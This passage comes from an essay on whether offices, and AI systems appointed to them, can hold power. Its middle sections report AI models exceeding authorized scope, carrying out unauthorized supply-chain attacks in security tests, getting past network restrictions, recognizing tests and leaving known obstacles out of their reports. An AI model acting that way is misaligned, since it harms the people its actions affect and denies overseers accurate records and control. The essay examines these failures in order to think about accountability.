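In *The Asymmetric Society* (1982) and *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), the American sociologist James Coleman gave a more exact account of how positions and people fit together. He described the modern organization as a structure of positions that people fill for a time. Each position has its own duties, rights and resources. He called such an organization a corporate actor. It can own things, make contracts and pursue interests, and its interests may differ from those of everyone who works for it.

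Coleman defined authority as a right to control someone's actions, and he noticed that organizations need two transfers of this right. When Ana's clerk takes the job, he gives the city, not Ana, the right to direct some of his work. The city then delegates the use of that right to whoever heads the permit office. This explains why Ana does something wrong if she sends him to collect her dry cleaning, even if he doesn't mind and it takes no longer than filing. The right belongs to the city, which let her use it for other purposes.

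On Coleman's account, then, people are not the only bearers of power. He still thought that social scientists should generally explain what a system does through the actions of its parts, above all individuals. As the traffic jam example suggests, he could consistently accept something close to the explanation claim while rejecting the bearer claim. But the bearer in his account is the organization as a whole, and a position is only a place within it. As far as this description goes, a machine could fill a position that has its own duties, rights and resources, just as a human could.

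### Does it matter who fills the posts?

From 1969 onwards, two Marxists argued in the *New Left Review* about how much it matters who holds state posts. Ralph Miliband, a political scientist in London, had just published *The State in Capitalist Society*, which documented how many ministers, judges, generals and senior civil servants in Western countries came from the same classes, schools and social circles as the people running big business. Nicos Poulantzas, a Greek theorist working in Paris, praised the book but thought this evidence missed the point. He argued that if a state serves capitalists' interests, it does so because of its place in a capitalist system, whatever its ministers' backgrounds. He even suggested that it serves capitalists best when they don't govern in person.

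Miliband answered that this left the people who run a state with nothing to decide. If the system dictates what they do, he said, it makes no real difference whether a country has a parliamentary government or a fascist one. The reply is strong because both kinds of government have existed under capitalism, and the difference between them was a matter of life and death for millions of people.

Chile soon provided a rough test. In August 1973 General Carlos Prats, who believed that the army should stay out of politics, resigned as its commander. Augusto Pinochet succeeded him, and less than three weeks later he helped to overthrow the elected socialist president, Salvador Allende. The two men used the same post very differently, which favours Miliband. But Prats resigned because most of his generals had turned against him, so his post no longer gave him real command of the army. Allende, too,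 still held his office when the air force bombed the presidential palace. A defender of Poulantzas can reply that the forces opposed to Allende would have found another general.

Poulantzas thought it hardly matters who fills an office, but he denied that the office itself has any power. In *Political Power and Social Classes* (1968), he wrote that, strictly speaking, the institutions of the state have no power and only social classes do. Miliband later objected that this takes away whatever independence those institutions might have.

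### Power without lifting a finger

Most of these arguments assume that having power means being able to do something. Abizadeh (2025) disputes this in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*. His main example is a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess what he wants and carry it out before he says a word. They murder a police officer who is building a case against him, and he never learns that the officer existed. The godfather has done nothing, but it would be odd to call him lucky rather than powerful.

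Abizadeh's test for any kind of power is whether an outcome would come about if the person favoured it. By this test, people can have power they dislike. John Stuart Mill deplored the control that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but he still had it. To exercise power actively, a person must also bring about the outcome through intentional actions suitably connected to what she favours. Someone who gets what she favours without acting has what Abizadeh calls elicitory power. If she has it because of her position in a set of social relations, it is also structural power. Other people, whom he calls regulators, keep such positions stable by recognizing them and expecting everyone else to do the same.

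He varies the story of the godfather to show that fear of punishment isn't essential. One godfather is a figurehead who couldn't hurt anybody. His men carry out his wishes because their gang would lose its standing if he fell, and because his wishes give them a way to coordinate. Another is bedridden and his rivals are all dead, but his men serve him because they can't imagine doing anything else.

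Officeholders have this kind of power too. Once architects know that Ana wants staircases 120 centimetres wide, they draw them that way, and she never has to refuse a plan. When Ben takes over and they learn that he accepts 100, they draw narrower ones. Neither has issued an order, but what people build varies with what the officeholder prefers. This is due partly to the holder's discretion and partly to the position, since architects did not follow Ben's preferences when he managed a restaurant.

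Power is easy to confuse with benefit. Abizadeh gives the example of a town with a clean water system that will need no maintenance in his lifetime. The residents always get the water they want, but this gives them no power over the supply, because if they wanted kombucha instead, the taps would still run with water. That seems right. He is less convincing about a small business owner who can't move his firm but enjoys low taxes because the government fears that hundreds of others will move theirs. Abizadeh argues that this man has structural power, because if he came to prefer higher taxes, for instance to pay for a better-educated workforce, the other owners would too, and taxes would rise. But this depends on why his preference changes. If the economy changes and every owner's interests change with it, taxes do follow his preference. If he alone changes his mind after reading a persuasive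 book, taxes stay the same. Keith Dowding, whom Abizadeh criticizes, calls cases of this kind "systematic luck", and that seems the better description here.

Abizadeh ascribes power only to intentional agents, meaning beings that have preferences and intentions. An office has no preferences, so it cannot have power in his sense. Some writers also speak of the power of structures, a use he sets aside as a different subject without rejecting it. He explains this use with the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Pressing a button triggers a doorbell's ring, but only because somebody connected the button to the bell. Similarly, Ana's signature on a refusal triggers events that end with an empty building site, and the office, like the doorbell's wiring, is part of what connects the two. An office can therefore have power in the sense that it affects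 what a signature causes. This causal role is real, but it is not power over people, just as a doorbell's wiring has no power over visitors.

### Decisions that nobody wanted

Some philosophers think groups can be intentional agents, which would let certain offices pass Abizadeh's test. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued for this view in *Group Agency* (2011), using a voting puzzle that legal scholars had noticed earlier. Suppose a three-member board decides on permits and must grant one if the staircase and the fire doors are both adequate.

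| | Is the staircase adequate? | Are the fire doors adequate? | Should the bar get a permit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes only on the permit, it refuses but can't give a reason, because most members think the staircase is adequate and most think the fire doors are. If it votes on each point and applies the code, it grants a permit that two of its three members oppose. List and Pettit argue that, to be consistent, a group must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject, and that it then makes sense to speak of the group's own view.

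A single-headed office can end up in the same situation over time. Suppose Ana ruled that only seated guests count towards a bar's capacity, and Ben later ruled that a staircase 100 centimetres wide is enough for fifty guests. Someone then applies to open a bar with fifty seats, standing room for two hundred more, and a staircase exactly 100 centimetres wide. Ana would refuse because she wants a 120-centimetre staircase, and Ben would refuse because he would count the people standing. But if the office has to treat like cases alike, it must follow both rulings and grant the permit.

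All of this is consistent with the explanation claim. The votes, the past rulings and people's acceptance of the procedure fully explain both permits, and Ben could still overturn Ana's ruling if the rules allow it. But the examples refute the idea that an office's decisions always carry out the will of some person in it. The owner of the fifty-seat bar gets his permit and the neighbours have to put up with the noise, though no head of the office, past or present, wanted this result. In Weber's terms the decision has authority, because people comply with it, but it is hard to find anyone whose power it shows. One could name the council members who adopted the rule about like cases, but they never thought about this bar, and some of them might have opposed it.

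It is harder to say whether the board has a will. List and Pettit's board has a method for reaching consistent views and acting on them, which is much of what people mean by a will, but it doesn't care how things turn out. If favouring an outcome requires caring about it, then the board favours nothing, and neither does Ben's office with its two inherited rulings.

### The office as source and channel

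A possible compromise is that an office is a source of power and a channel for it, but the holder of the power is always a person. Strictly, the ordinance confers the power, but since Ana gets it by taking up the office, calling the office a source does little harm. This agrees with Mills that people owe their power to their positions, and with Weber that power needs a will. It also fits Abizadeh's description of people as having structural power in virtue of their positions.

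Ana can have this power for a limited time and on strict conditions, even though she can't sell it, leave it to her children, or use it for her own purposes. Likewise, a citizen can't sell her vote, but it is still hers. A trustee who manages an orphan's inheritance legally owns it, though he may spend it only for the orphan's benefit.

Boards are harder to fit into the compromise. No member of a planning board can refuse a permit alone, so if only people can have the power to refuse one, the members must have it together. Abizadeh illustrates shared power with three assassins, any two of whom can push a car over a cliff, though none can do it alone. Each has some power together with the others. But the assassins can push the car because they have muscles, whereas the members' votes amount to a refusal only under the rule for counting them. A defender of the compromise can say that this only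 shows again that the office is the source of the power.

The compromise works less well for legal powers than for power in Weber's sense. A rule is enough to confer a legal power, and rules often give powers to offices by name. When a statute empowers "the head of the permit office", a lawyer can say that the office has the power without believing that the office wants anything. But someone who says that the permit office got its way against the bar owner is either speaking loosely about Ana or crediting the office with a will.

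So the bearer claim seems true of Weber's *Macht* and false of legal powers. Authority falls somewhere in between. A contractor who receives a stop-work order on the permit office's letterhead, with an illegible signature, will probably obey it and may never wonder who signed. Under Weber's definition, the authority is easiest to ascribe to the office. To deny this, one has to rely on his additional remark about a person who issues orders, and that remark may simply reflect that only people could issue orders in 1920.

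### One person or everybody

People who say that an office's power is only the power of people may mean the officeholder or everyone who sustains the office. Each version of the claim has difficulties that the other avoids.

The permit office keeps its power when Ana retires. Anyone who says the power belongs to the officeholder must therefore mean whoever holds the office at the time, and one can't say who that is without mentioning the office or the rule that creates it.

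Reducing the power to everyone who sustains the office avoids this difficulty. One could say, without mentioning an office, that if anyone has a letter of appointment that most members of the council have signed, then the clerks will file that person's decisions, contractors will stop work when told to, and judges will issue injunctions. But the council members, clerks and judges hold offices too, so one has to redescribe them in the same way, along with the people who appointed them. In 1970 the American philosopher David Lewis showed how to define a set of interdependent terms by describing the whole pattern at once, with a variable in place of each term. One could probably describe a city government this way. The description would run to thousands of pages, but it would support the explanation claim.

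It would not tell us who has the power. Most people in the pattern have no opinion about the bar, and one of them is the bar's owner, who paid the application fee and has always obeyed the office about his other properties. If power means getting one's own way, these people have no power over the bar, but Ana does, because she wanted to stop it and it stopped.

A defender of the reductive account can easily switch between its two versions in an argument. When an opponent points out that the power survives Ana's retirement, the defender says that it was never hers alone and points to the clerks and judges. When the opponent points out that the clerks and judges have no wishes about the bar, the defender points back to Ana. Each reply is reasonable, but the first explains why a signature has an effect, while the second identifies whose wishes it carries out.

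The choice also affects whom to blame. If the refusal was malicious, the bar owner has a complaint against Ana, and it would be absurd for him to resent the clerk who filed it. If the ordinance is unjust, for example because it bars some ethnic group from owning a business, the people who sustain it share the responsibility. Abizadeh suggests that those who couldn't have changed the outcome alone may have an excuse and may be unable to prevent it from happening again, though he still allows some demands on them. A clerk could at least join the others in refusing to file such decisions.

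The long description in terms of letters and signatures begins with "any person", but the clerks and contractors respond to the letter of appointment and the signature, and most never meet the person. They might respond the same way if the letter named something other than a person, depending on what they are ready to accept, and neither version of the reductive account rules this out.

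## What an AI system would need in order to hold an office

If the council amended its ordinance and appointed an AI system to Ana's office, clerks could file the system's refusals and contractors could stop work when it told them to, as they did for her. But the system might only do the work of the office without holding it, as a pocket calculator does work that clerks once did. To hold the office, it would have to be eligible, and somebody would have to appoint it. It would have to stay within the office's sphere of competence and treat the building code as a reason for its decisions, rather than merely happen to comply with it. Somebody would also need a way to hold it accountable for those decisions.

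### Eligibility and appointment

Whether an AI system is eligible for an office depends mostly on the wording of the law. The ordinance requires a pass in the examination, which a recent language model could probably manage. It doesn't require candidates to be human, because the council had only ever dealt with human ones. But courts tend to give such texts their ordinary meaning. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that an AI system can't be an inventor, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an individual, by which Congress meant a human being. A court would probably read "an individual who has passed the examination" the same way. A council can quickly amend its ordinance, but constitutions are harder to change. Opponents of the virtual minister that Albania's government presented in 2025 called the appointment unconstitutional.

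It is harder to say what the council would be appointing. Ana was one woman, but a language model is a large file of numbers. A supplier can run thousands of copies at once, so the same model could head the permit offices of four hundred cities at the same time. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, object to the idea of replacing a given number of civil servants with a given number of AI systems, because AI systems don't come in countable units.

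Suppliers also change their models. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the letter of appointment names "the supplier's current model", each new model takes the office automatically, just as a rule made Rex's son king, except that the supplier's engineers choose the successor. If the letter names one fixed version, the supplier may stop running it. Schmitz and Bryson mention that a provider can go bankrupt or lose interest, and they warn that a system a government depends on can be used for blackmail. A careful council would appoint one version with one set of instructions, and treat a change to either as a new appointment that requires a new examination.

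In Weber's account, officeholders take on a duty of faithfulness by free contract. A language model can produce the words of an oath, but it is doubtful that this counts as accepting a duty. This is less of an obstacle because some offices don't need a willing holder. Courts summon reluctant jurors, and the City of London once fined men who refused to serve as sheriff.

### Companies as directors

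Some company law already allows officeholders that aren't human. In Britain, one company can be a director of another. It is listed on the public register, votes at board meetings, and owes the same duties as any other director. In France, a company that sits on another's board must name a permanent human representative, who is liable as if the seat were their own. Germany and Delaware allow only human directors. Since lawmakers have gone both ways, a non-human officeholder can't be a contradiction in terms.

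The corporate director is a precedent of limited use for AI systems. A company can own property and pay damages, but humans must make its decisions. An AI system can produce a decision without a human, but it owns nothing and no court recognizes it as a legal person. So the precedent shows that a non-human can hold an office's legal powers, but not that a non-human can exercise them.

Company law shows what can go wrong when an office-holder is not a human being. In *Revenue and Customs Commissioners v Holland* (2010), the UK Supreme Court considered 42 companies that shared a single director, which was itself a company. Michael Holland, a director of that company, made the decisions. The 42 companies paid unlawful dividends and left a tax bill they couldn't meet. The tax authority tried to recover money from Holland and lost by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that everything he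 had done was part of his job as a director of the corporate director, so he had never been a director of the 42 companies himself.

By then Parliament had begun to close the gap. Since 2008, every British company has needed at least one human director. In 2015 Parliament went further and passed a ban on most corporate directors, but governments did not bring it into force for years. A council that wanted an AI system on its planning board could easily copy the earlier rule and require at least one human member. For a post with only one holder, like Ana's, that rule would bar the system.

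### Staying within the sphere of competence

Ana's signature can't raise the bar owner's property tax. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, could change the bill if it had access to the city's tax records. The change would be as invalid as Ana's signature, but the bill would still go out and the owner might well pay it.

AI developers call this problem staying within scope, and in September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of it. The company had planned to release the model in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model deceived users more than its predecessor did in internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model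 "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope or on how it reported its work to users.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI had reduced the same model's tendency to stop before completing a task, which the company calls "model laziness". But the more persistent model also reached for outside tools and services in cases where that could be unsafe, and Jain found it difficult to balance persistence and safety. Cities have the same difficulty with building inspectors, who would inspect very little if they turned back at every locked gate but would be trespassing if they climbed the fence.

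Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra had given mixed results. OpenAI reported that it was better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorized supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs, and the still older GPT-5.5 never did, in a smaller set of tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes went ahead even when it was instructed that anything not listed was out of bounds.

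Both findings can be true. OpenAI was describing a whole suite of tests, while the Institute tested for one kind of misconduct, without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and warned that the model may have detected that the environment was simulated. The Institute's result is probably more useful to a council, because most applications never tempt an officeholder to exceed her powers. A model that does well on average could still regularly exceed its powers in the few cases where a rule prevents it from finishing a job.

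OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models that September, after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the safety report in which OpenAI rates both models about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests, so its good results are weaker evidence of how it behaves outside them.

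The fault in reporting may be the worse of the two for an office, because supervisors, successors and judges rely on its files. If a permit system couldn't open the fire report and didn't mention this in its reasons, the bar owner's appeal would start from a false record without either side knowing.

OpenAI is investigating the omissions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) adds that the company has built a central system called Control Room, which monitors the models and can stop them. A city could similarly give the permit system no access to tax records. The system then couldn't leave its sphere of competence, whatever it was inclined to do, whereas Ana stayed within hers because she knew where it ended.

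### Rule by offices and rule by code

The city's solution is an example of what the sociologist A. Aneesh called "algocracy", or rule by code, in contrast to bureaucracy, which is rule by offices. His *Virtual Migration* (2006) describes how software coordinated Indian programmers who worked remotely for American companies, with relatively little supervision. A bureaucracy teaches people its rules and disciplines those who break them, while code shapes the setting in which people work so that they can take only permitted actions.

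When the permit office used paper, Ben could write out a permit without a fire certificate, though he would have broken a rule and his superior might have found out. Now his screen has a "Grant" button that stays grey until he types in a certificate number. This works even if he doesn't accept the rule or know it exists. The screen blocks him but doesn't command him, so in Weber's terms it has no authority over him.

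Older government software belongs entirely to Aneesh's world of code, but language models fit it badly. A city would instruct a model in ordinary sentences, much as it instructs Ben, and the model might not do as it was told. The AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it. Many employees have broken rules for the same reasons.

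This is some evidence that a language model can represent a rule as a rule, although the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its action. It is also evidence that the model fails to treat the rule as the kind of reason it is meant to be. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an order from a legitimate authority replaces some of the considerations a person would otherwise have weighed, rather than being added to them. If Ana may not approve a staircase without a fire certificate, she can't defend approving one by saying that she looked at the stairs and thought they were fine. An officeholder who respects rules only when he sees the harm in breaking them is still deciding by his own judgment, even if he consults the rules.

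Human officeholders don't always meet Raz's standard either. H. L. A. Hart thought a legal system needs officeholders who accept its rules as standards, but he allowed that they might do so out of self-interest, habit, or a wish to do as others do. If such acceptance is enough, an AI system that applied the building code consistently, corrected its own mistakes and pointed out other people's would come close to qualifying, though someone could still object that it only imitates acceptance.

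### Miller's argument against robots in office

In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* (2025), the philosopher Seumas Miller argues that robots can fill simple organizational roles but not institutional roles in the proper sense. Miller defines an organization as a structure in which people act together for a shared end, good or bad. An institution is an organization with a moral dimension, and it ought to provide some collective good, such as security or knowledge. The role of a police officer is institutional. The right to arrest an offender derives partly from the good of community security, and moral principles such as the ban on killing innocent people limit it. So whoever fills the role takes on rights and duties that are largely moral.

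Miller begins with two men lifting a piano onto a truck. Both want the piano on the truck, each does his part because he believes the other is doing his, and neither could manage alone. Two robots could lift the same piano and adjust to each other's movements just as well. But neither robot would have chosen the goal or have any beliefs about its partner; each would be carrying out a function that somebody programmed into it. Miller calls this a "joint doing" to distinguish it from joint action. If robots did this regularly in a warehouse and coped with some variety in the furniture, he would accept that they might occupy an organizational role.

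Miller argues that institutional roles are different because much of the work consists of deciding what the institution's ends amount to. The Allies' end in the Second World War was to win, but somebody had to decide what winning meant, and late in the war this came to include dropping atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. President Truman, military planners, scientists and pilots all had a part in it. A machine-learning system could not have predicted the decision from the history of earlier bombs. Robots choose only the means to ends that people have set, so Miller thinks they can take part in such decisions only as instruments.

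Miller holds that robots also lack moral agency, since they have no consciousness, feel neither pleasure nor pain, and don't care about anyone, including themselves. A robot can comply with a rule against killing, but not for the sake of the rule. On his account, institutional authority gives the person under it duties, and those duties mostly rest on moral ones. A robot can't have moral duties, so it can be under someone's causal control, as a car is under its driver's, but not under anyone's authority. It also can't justify its conduct to a superior. Only the people who design, own and operate it can answer for what it does.

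Miller considers the reply that engineers could give robots a substitute for moral judgment, for example by replacing "do not kill innocent people" with "do not fire at bipeds without rifles or uniforms". Such a rule works badly against spies and terrorists, who try to look like everybody else and can change their habits once they learn what the machine is programmed to detect. Moral principles also depend on one another. Whether a risk to civilians is unnecessary depends on what the military situation requires, so nobody can write a self-contained rule for civilians. Fairness requires different things of a teacher with her pupils and a police officer with a suspect. Miller concludes that robots can do only specialized tasks under precise rules.

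He limits all this to robots that existed when he wrote, at the end of 2024, and their near successors. He thought it pointless to argue about later ones, since nobody could yet test their abilities.

### Which of Miller's premises still hold

The premise about specialized tasks no longer holds. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra for work that includes building financial models, drafting investment memos and doing legal research. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes the tests behind the company's claims. In one, the model gets a detailed legal brief and must find the relevant facts across several documents and produce work that meets every requirement. An invented citation counts as a material error and reduces the main score to zero. OpenAI says Astra passed more than twice as often as a leading rival. These are the company's own figures and none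 of the tests involved public office, but this work is not a circumscribed domain with precise rules.

Another result is less encouraging for a permit office. On a test of financial analysis with real spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts, so it got more than a third wrong at least once. An office that has to treat like cases alike can't approve a staircase one day and reject an identical one the next. Ana and Ben also disagreed about staircases, but each was presumably consistent from day to day.

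The argument about substitutes for moral judgment has also weakened. A language model can apply "adequate for the expected number of guests" without anyone first translating it into a list of physical features. It can discuss smoke, crowds and drunken guests together because it learned from an enormous amount of text in which people did so. Miller could answer that this is still a substitute, though a much better one, since the model responds to how people use moral words and not to anything moral. But the quality of the substitute is what matters to the bar owner, so this answer would persuade only someone who thinks the motive behind a decision matters as well as its content.

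Miller's claim about ends is partly right, because no current AI system chose the purpose of the office it might work in. But Ana didn't choose hers either, and Weber would have thought it improper if she had. Miller says that determining an institution's ends consists largely of specifying existing ones as circumstances change. When Ana decided that "adequate" meant 120 centimetres, she specified the city's end of having safe buildings. An AI system that settles on 110 does the same, so by Miller's description it takes part in determining ends. Ana could also have concluded that the ordinance was a racket and resigned over it. An AI system can write a resignation letter, but it gives up no salary or career by doing so.

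Later AI systems don't settle Miller's claims about consciousness and caring, because skill at drafting legal memos isn't evidence either way about whether a system cares, or could care, about the client. Miller mostly asserts that robots lack these capacities, citing others who have argued it, so his paper gives doubters little reason to change their minds. His argument that holding an office requires moral agency also doesn't fully support his conclusion. He writes that institutional rights and duties depend on moral ones "frequently, if not invariably", which leaves room for offices whose duties carry little moral weight, such as issuing dog licences. And companies that serve as directors of other companies hold a position with serious duties, although companies feel nothing. Miller thinks only individuals act, so he would presumably reply that the people behind the company really have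 the duties.

### Agency without a moral sense

Miller treats a robot as either a moral agent or an instrument, and two other philosophers describe something in between. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) starts from Daniel Dennett's idea that we may treat something as having beliefs and aims when this helps us explain what it does. It helps little to say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, because the explanation in terms of a metal strip and a switch is just as short. It is much more useful to say that a chess program is protecting its queen.

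List, who worked out the theory of group agents with Philip Pettit, holds that a system has free will if we have good explanatory reasons to view it as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control the resulting actions. This test doesn't require a mysterious inner property, a random algorithm or unpredictable output. Suppose the permit system refuses the rooftop bar because two hundred guests couldn't get down one narrow staircase in a fire, but would have granted the permit if the plans had shown a second staircase. If this explains the refusal better than any account of the system's circuits does, the system passes List's test. Arash Abizadeh holds that only intentional agents can have power, so the system would also meet his condition, which an office by itself does not.

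Being fit to take the blame requires much more. In their book on group agents, List and Pettit argue that it makes sense to hold an agent responsible when it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. These conditions do not include having feelings. List and Pettit wrote them for companies and governments, but one can also apply them to AI systems, where the second condition is disputed. Miller would say that no machine understands a moral consideration. Under List and Pettit's approach, one would investigate this case by case.

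AbuMusab makes a more modest claim in *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, arguing that language models in the form of chatbots are social agents because they can hold a conversation. He assumes that AI systems are agents of some kind. To hold a conversation, in his sense, a chatbot must give coherent and relevant replies, keep this up for a reasonable time, and cope with remarks nobody planned for. Conversation also relies on hints, as when John invites Jane to a party and she declines by saying she has to babysit. AbuMusab cites a study in which GPT-4, now an old model, understood such hints 84 percent of the time, compared with 86 to 92 percent for people.

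On AbuMusab's account, the ability to converse isn't enough to make a chatbot a social agent. People must also treat their exchanges with it as conversations, so a chatbot that everybody regarded as a search engine wouldn't qualify. A teddy bear doesn't qualify either, even if people talk to it, because it can't reply. AbuMusab rejects the view that only something with the full human set of beliefs, desires and feelings can be an agent. Infants and many animals act socially without it, and we don't hold them morally responsible.

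A permit office needs a system that can converse in this sense, because applicants ask questions that no form foresees. AbuMusab's condition about acceptance resembles John Searle's view that a status lasts while people recognize it. AbuMusab leaves open how many people have to accept a chatbot as a social agent. For an office, the rules partly settle this. The council's vote would make the system head of the permit office even if most residents disliked the idea, though it would get little done if the clerks refused to file its decisions. The social agency AbuMusab describes is enough for Miller's organizational role. Because AbuMusab separates social from moral agency, he doesn't have to claim that a chatbot is a moral agent.

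### Answering for decisions

A council can remove an AI system more easily than it can remove Ana, because the system has no tenure, pension or lawyer and can be switched off in a moment. But removing the system may achieve less. Ana's habits leave with her, whereas a replacement from the same supplier may have the same fault, and the dismissed version may still be deciding permits in the next town.

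Sanctions are the bigger problem. Schmitz and Bryson argue that anyone who takes part in a system of accountability must respond to penalties. People respond because they don't want to spend their limited lives in jail, and because they value their rank and their families' security. Schmitz and Bryson draw on a description of public service as a bargain in which civil servants accept limits on their freedom of action in return for stability and protection from blame. An AI system has no stake in that freedom, stability or protection.

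Developers can retrain a model to change its behaviour, as a penalty is meant to, without the model having to suffer. But retraining doesn't give the owner of a wrongly closed bar anyone to hold responsible for a closure that has already happened. Courts fine companies even though companies feel nothing, but those fines work because shareholders lose money and managers fear for their jobs. Schmitz and Bryson say a penalty has to reach people in the end.

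They call an arrangement in which responsibility disappears between people and machines an "ethics sink". They say AI systems need not create ethics sinks, which they blame on the choices of the people who design the technology and the institution. Their remedy has three parts. Clear and just lines of accountability must run through human beings. People who work with an AI system must be able to verify that it functions correctly. A government should introduce AI only where it damages neither the faithful execution of legislation nor stewardship, by which they mean the long-term stability that a public service provides.

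In the permit office, Ben would remain head and answer to the council. He might recalculate the capacity of every twentieth staircase himself. That would catch wrong answers, but it wouldn't easily catch the fault in GPT-6.2's reporting, because a reader can't tell from a file which obstacle it omits. To find that fault, he would have to compare the record with what the system did, and the council would have to pay for the time this takes.

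The condition about stewardship is less obvious. It draws on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka's idea that a public service benefits from the variety of its staff's moral outlooks. Strict and lenient clerks correct one another, and somebody will question or report a bad instruction. When Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin in 1920, many senior civil servants individually refused to work for him. If one model had done all their jobs, he would have needed the cooperation of only that model or whoever controlled it. The model might also have refused to work for him in every office at once, which would have been good in that case but alarming if the government had been lawful.

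Schmitz and Bryson don't want AI systems to hold offices. They would treat a system like the files, forms and hierarchy through which people run a bureaucracy, so that it extends human responsibility but has none of its own. They concede that recent systems, which are general-purpose and increasingly act by themselves, don't fit easily into the ordinary idea of a tool. But if a human official has to answer for every refusal the system issues, then that official holds the office and the system works for them.

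The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and María Carolina Jiménez think that officeholders also owe one another an account of how they use the powers entrusted to them, and that an institution works well only if they keep asking for and giving such accounts. Their article *Automating Anticorruption?* (2022) discusses using machine learning to detect corruption in public institutions. On a purely legal view, by contrast, corruption is a breach of rules, and software that spots breaches is simply a help.

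Automation could weaken officeholders' accountability to each other in two ways. If nobody can explain how an algorithm reached its result, the officeholders who rely on it can't account for what their institution did. And if software monitors officeholders, they may stop feeling that the institution's conduct is their own concern. For example, if a program flags the contracts of a procurement officer who writes specifications to suit her cousin's products, her colleagues might leave the matter to the program and never ask her about it. Ceva and Jiménez don't reject such programs, but want institutions to use them to help people answer to each other.

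An AI system that held an office would need to be a party to this exchange. It could give Ben its reasons for a refusal, as far as it reports them honestly. It could also notice that Ben had approved three 90-centimetre staircases and ask him why. Ben would probably owe somebody an answer, but it is hard to see why he would owe it to the system. He might type one in so that the council could read it later.

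## Official decisions made by machines and credited to officials

Suppose the permit system refuses a bar's application and Ben never sees it. The owner can appeal only against a decision, and a court may ask whether anybody made one. Judges of the Federal Court of Australia disagreed about a similar question in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), which concerned a letter that a tax office computer had put together.

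### A letter that matched nobody's conclusion

Joseph Pintarich, a businessman, had fallen years behind with his tax returns during a long divorce. In November 2014 he owed about 821,000 Australian dollars in tax and 335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. A statute gives the Commissioner of Taxation the power to cancel interest. The Commissioner had delegated that power to the office of Deputy Commissioner, and Ian Celantano, who worked in the Hobart branch, could use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

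The two men spoke by telephone. Celantano noted that Pintarich had to pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that once he paid, "it will all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to show his bank. Celantano typed some details into a program that produces form letters, and the resulting letter went out over the Deputy Commissioner's name without Celantano reading it. In it, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by the end of January as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Relying on the letter, the bank lent Pintarich the money, and he paid on time. The tax office then told him he still owed the old interest, which by August 2015 had grown to about $361,000.

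In 2016 the office cancelled part of the interest. Pintarich went to court to have that decision set aside, arguing that the office had already used its power when it sent the letter and could not use it again. All three appeal judges read the letter as he did, as an offer to settle the whole debt. But two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against him. In their view, a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he wasn't allowed to cancel more than $75,000. Nobody else had considered the request, so there had been no decision.

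The third judge, Duncan Kerr, would have asked whether the office was following its normal practice and whether outsiders would take the letter for a decision. Celantano had the authority, the request was on his desk, and the letter went out in the usual way. Kerr pointed out that a court's order is a decision even when a slip makes it differ from what the judge intended, and that there are procedures for correcting slips. If Celantano had dictated the letter and signed a faulty transcript without checking it, the office could not have disowned it. Some acts don't count even as apparent decisions, such as Kerr's example of a tax demand from a dog catcher. He thought the idea that a decision involves a human mental process was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

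The majority conceded that the result might seem unfair but thought such mix-ups would be rare. Kerr doubted that, given how much offices rely on software. His worry that offices could disown their letters is serious. Only the office knows what its staff were thinking, so under the majority's test it has the best evidence about whether its own letter counts as a decision.

The majority described what a decision generally involves and accepted that the description might not suit every question. If their test applied to every official act, a permit system that worked alone could never decide anything. Their case was also unusual because the court could compare a man's conclusions with the letter, which it couldn't do if a program had handled the application from start to finish.

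### Section 495A and the minister's computers

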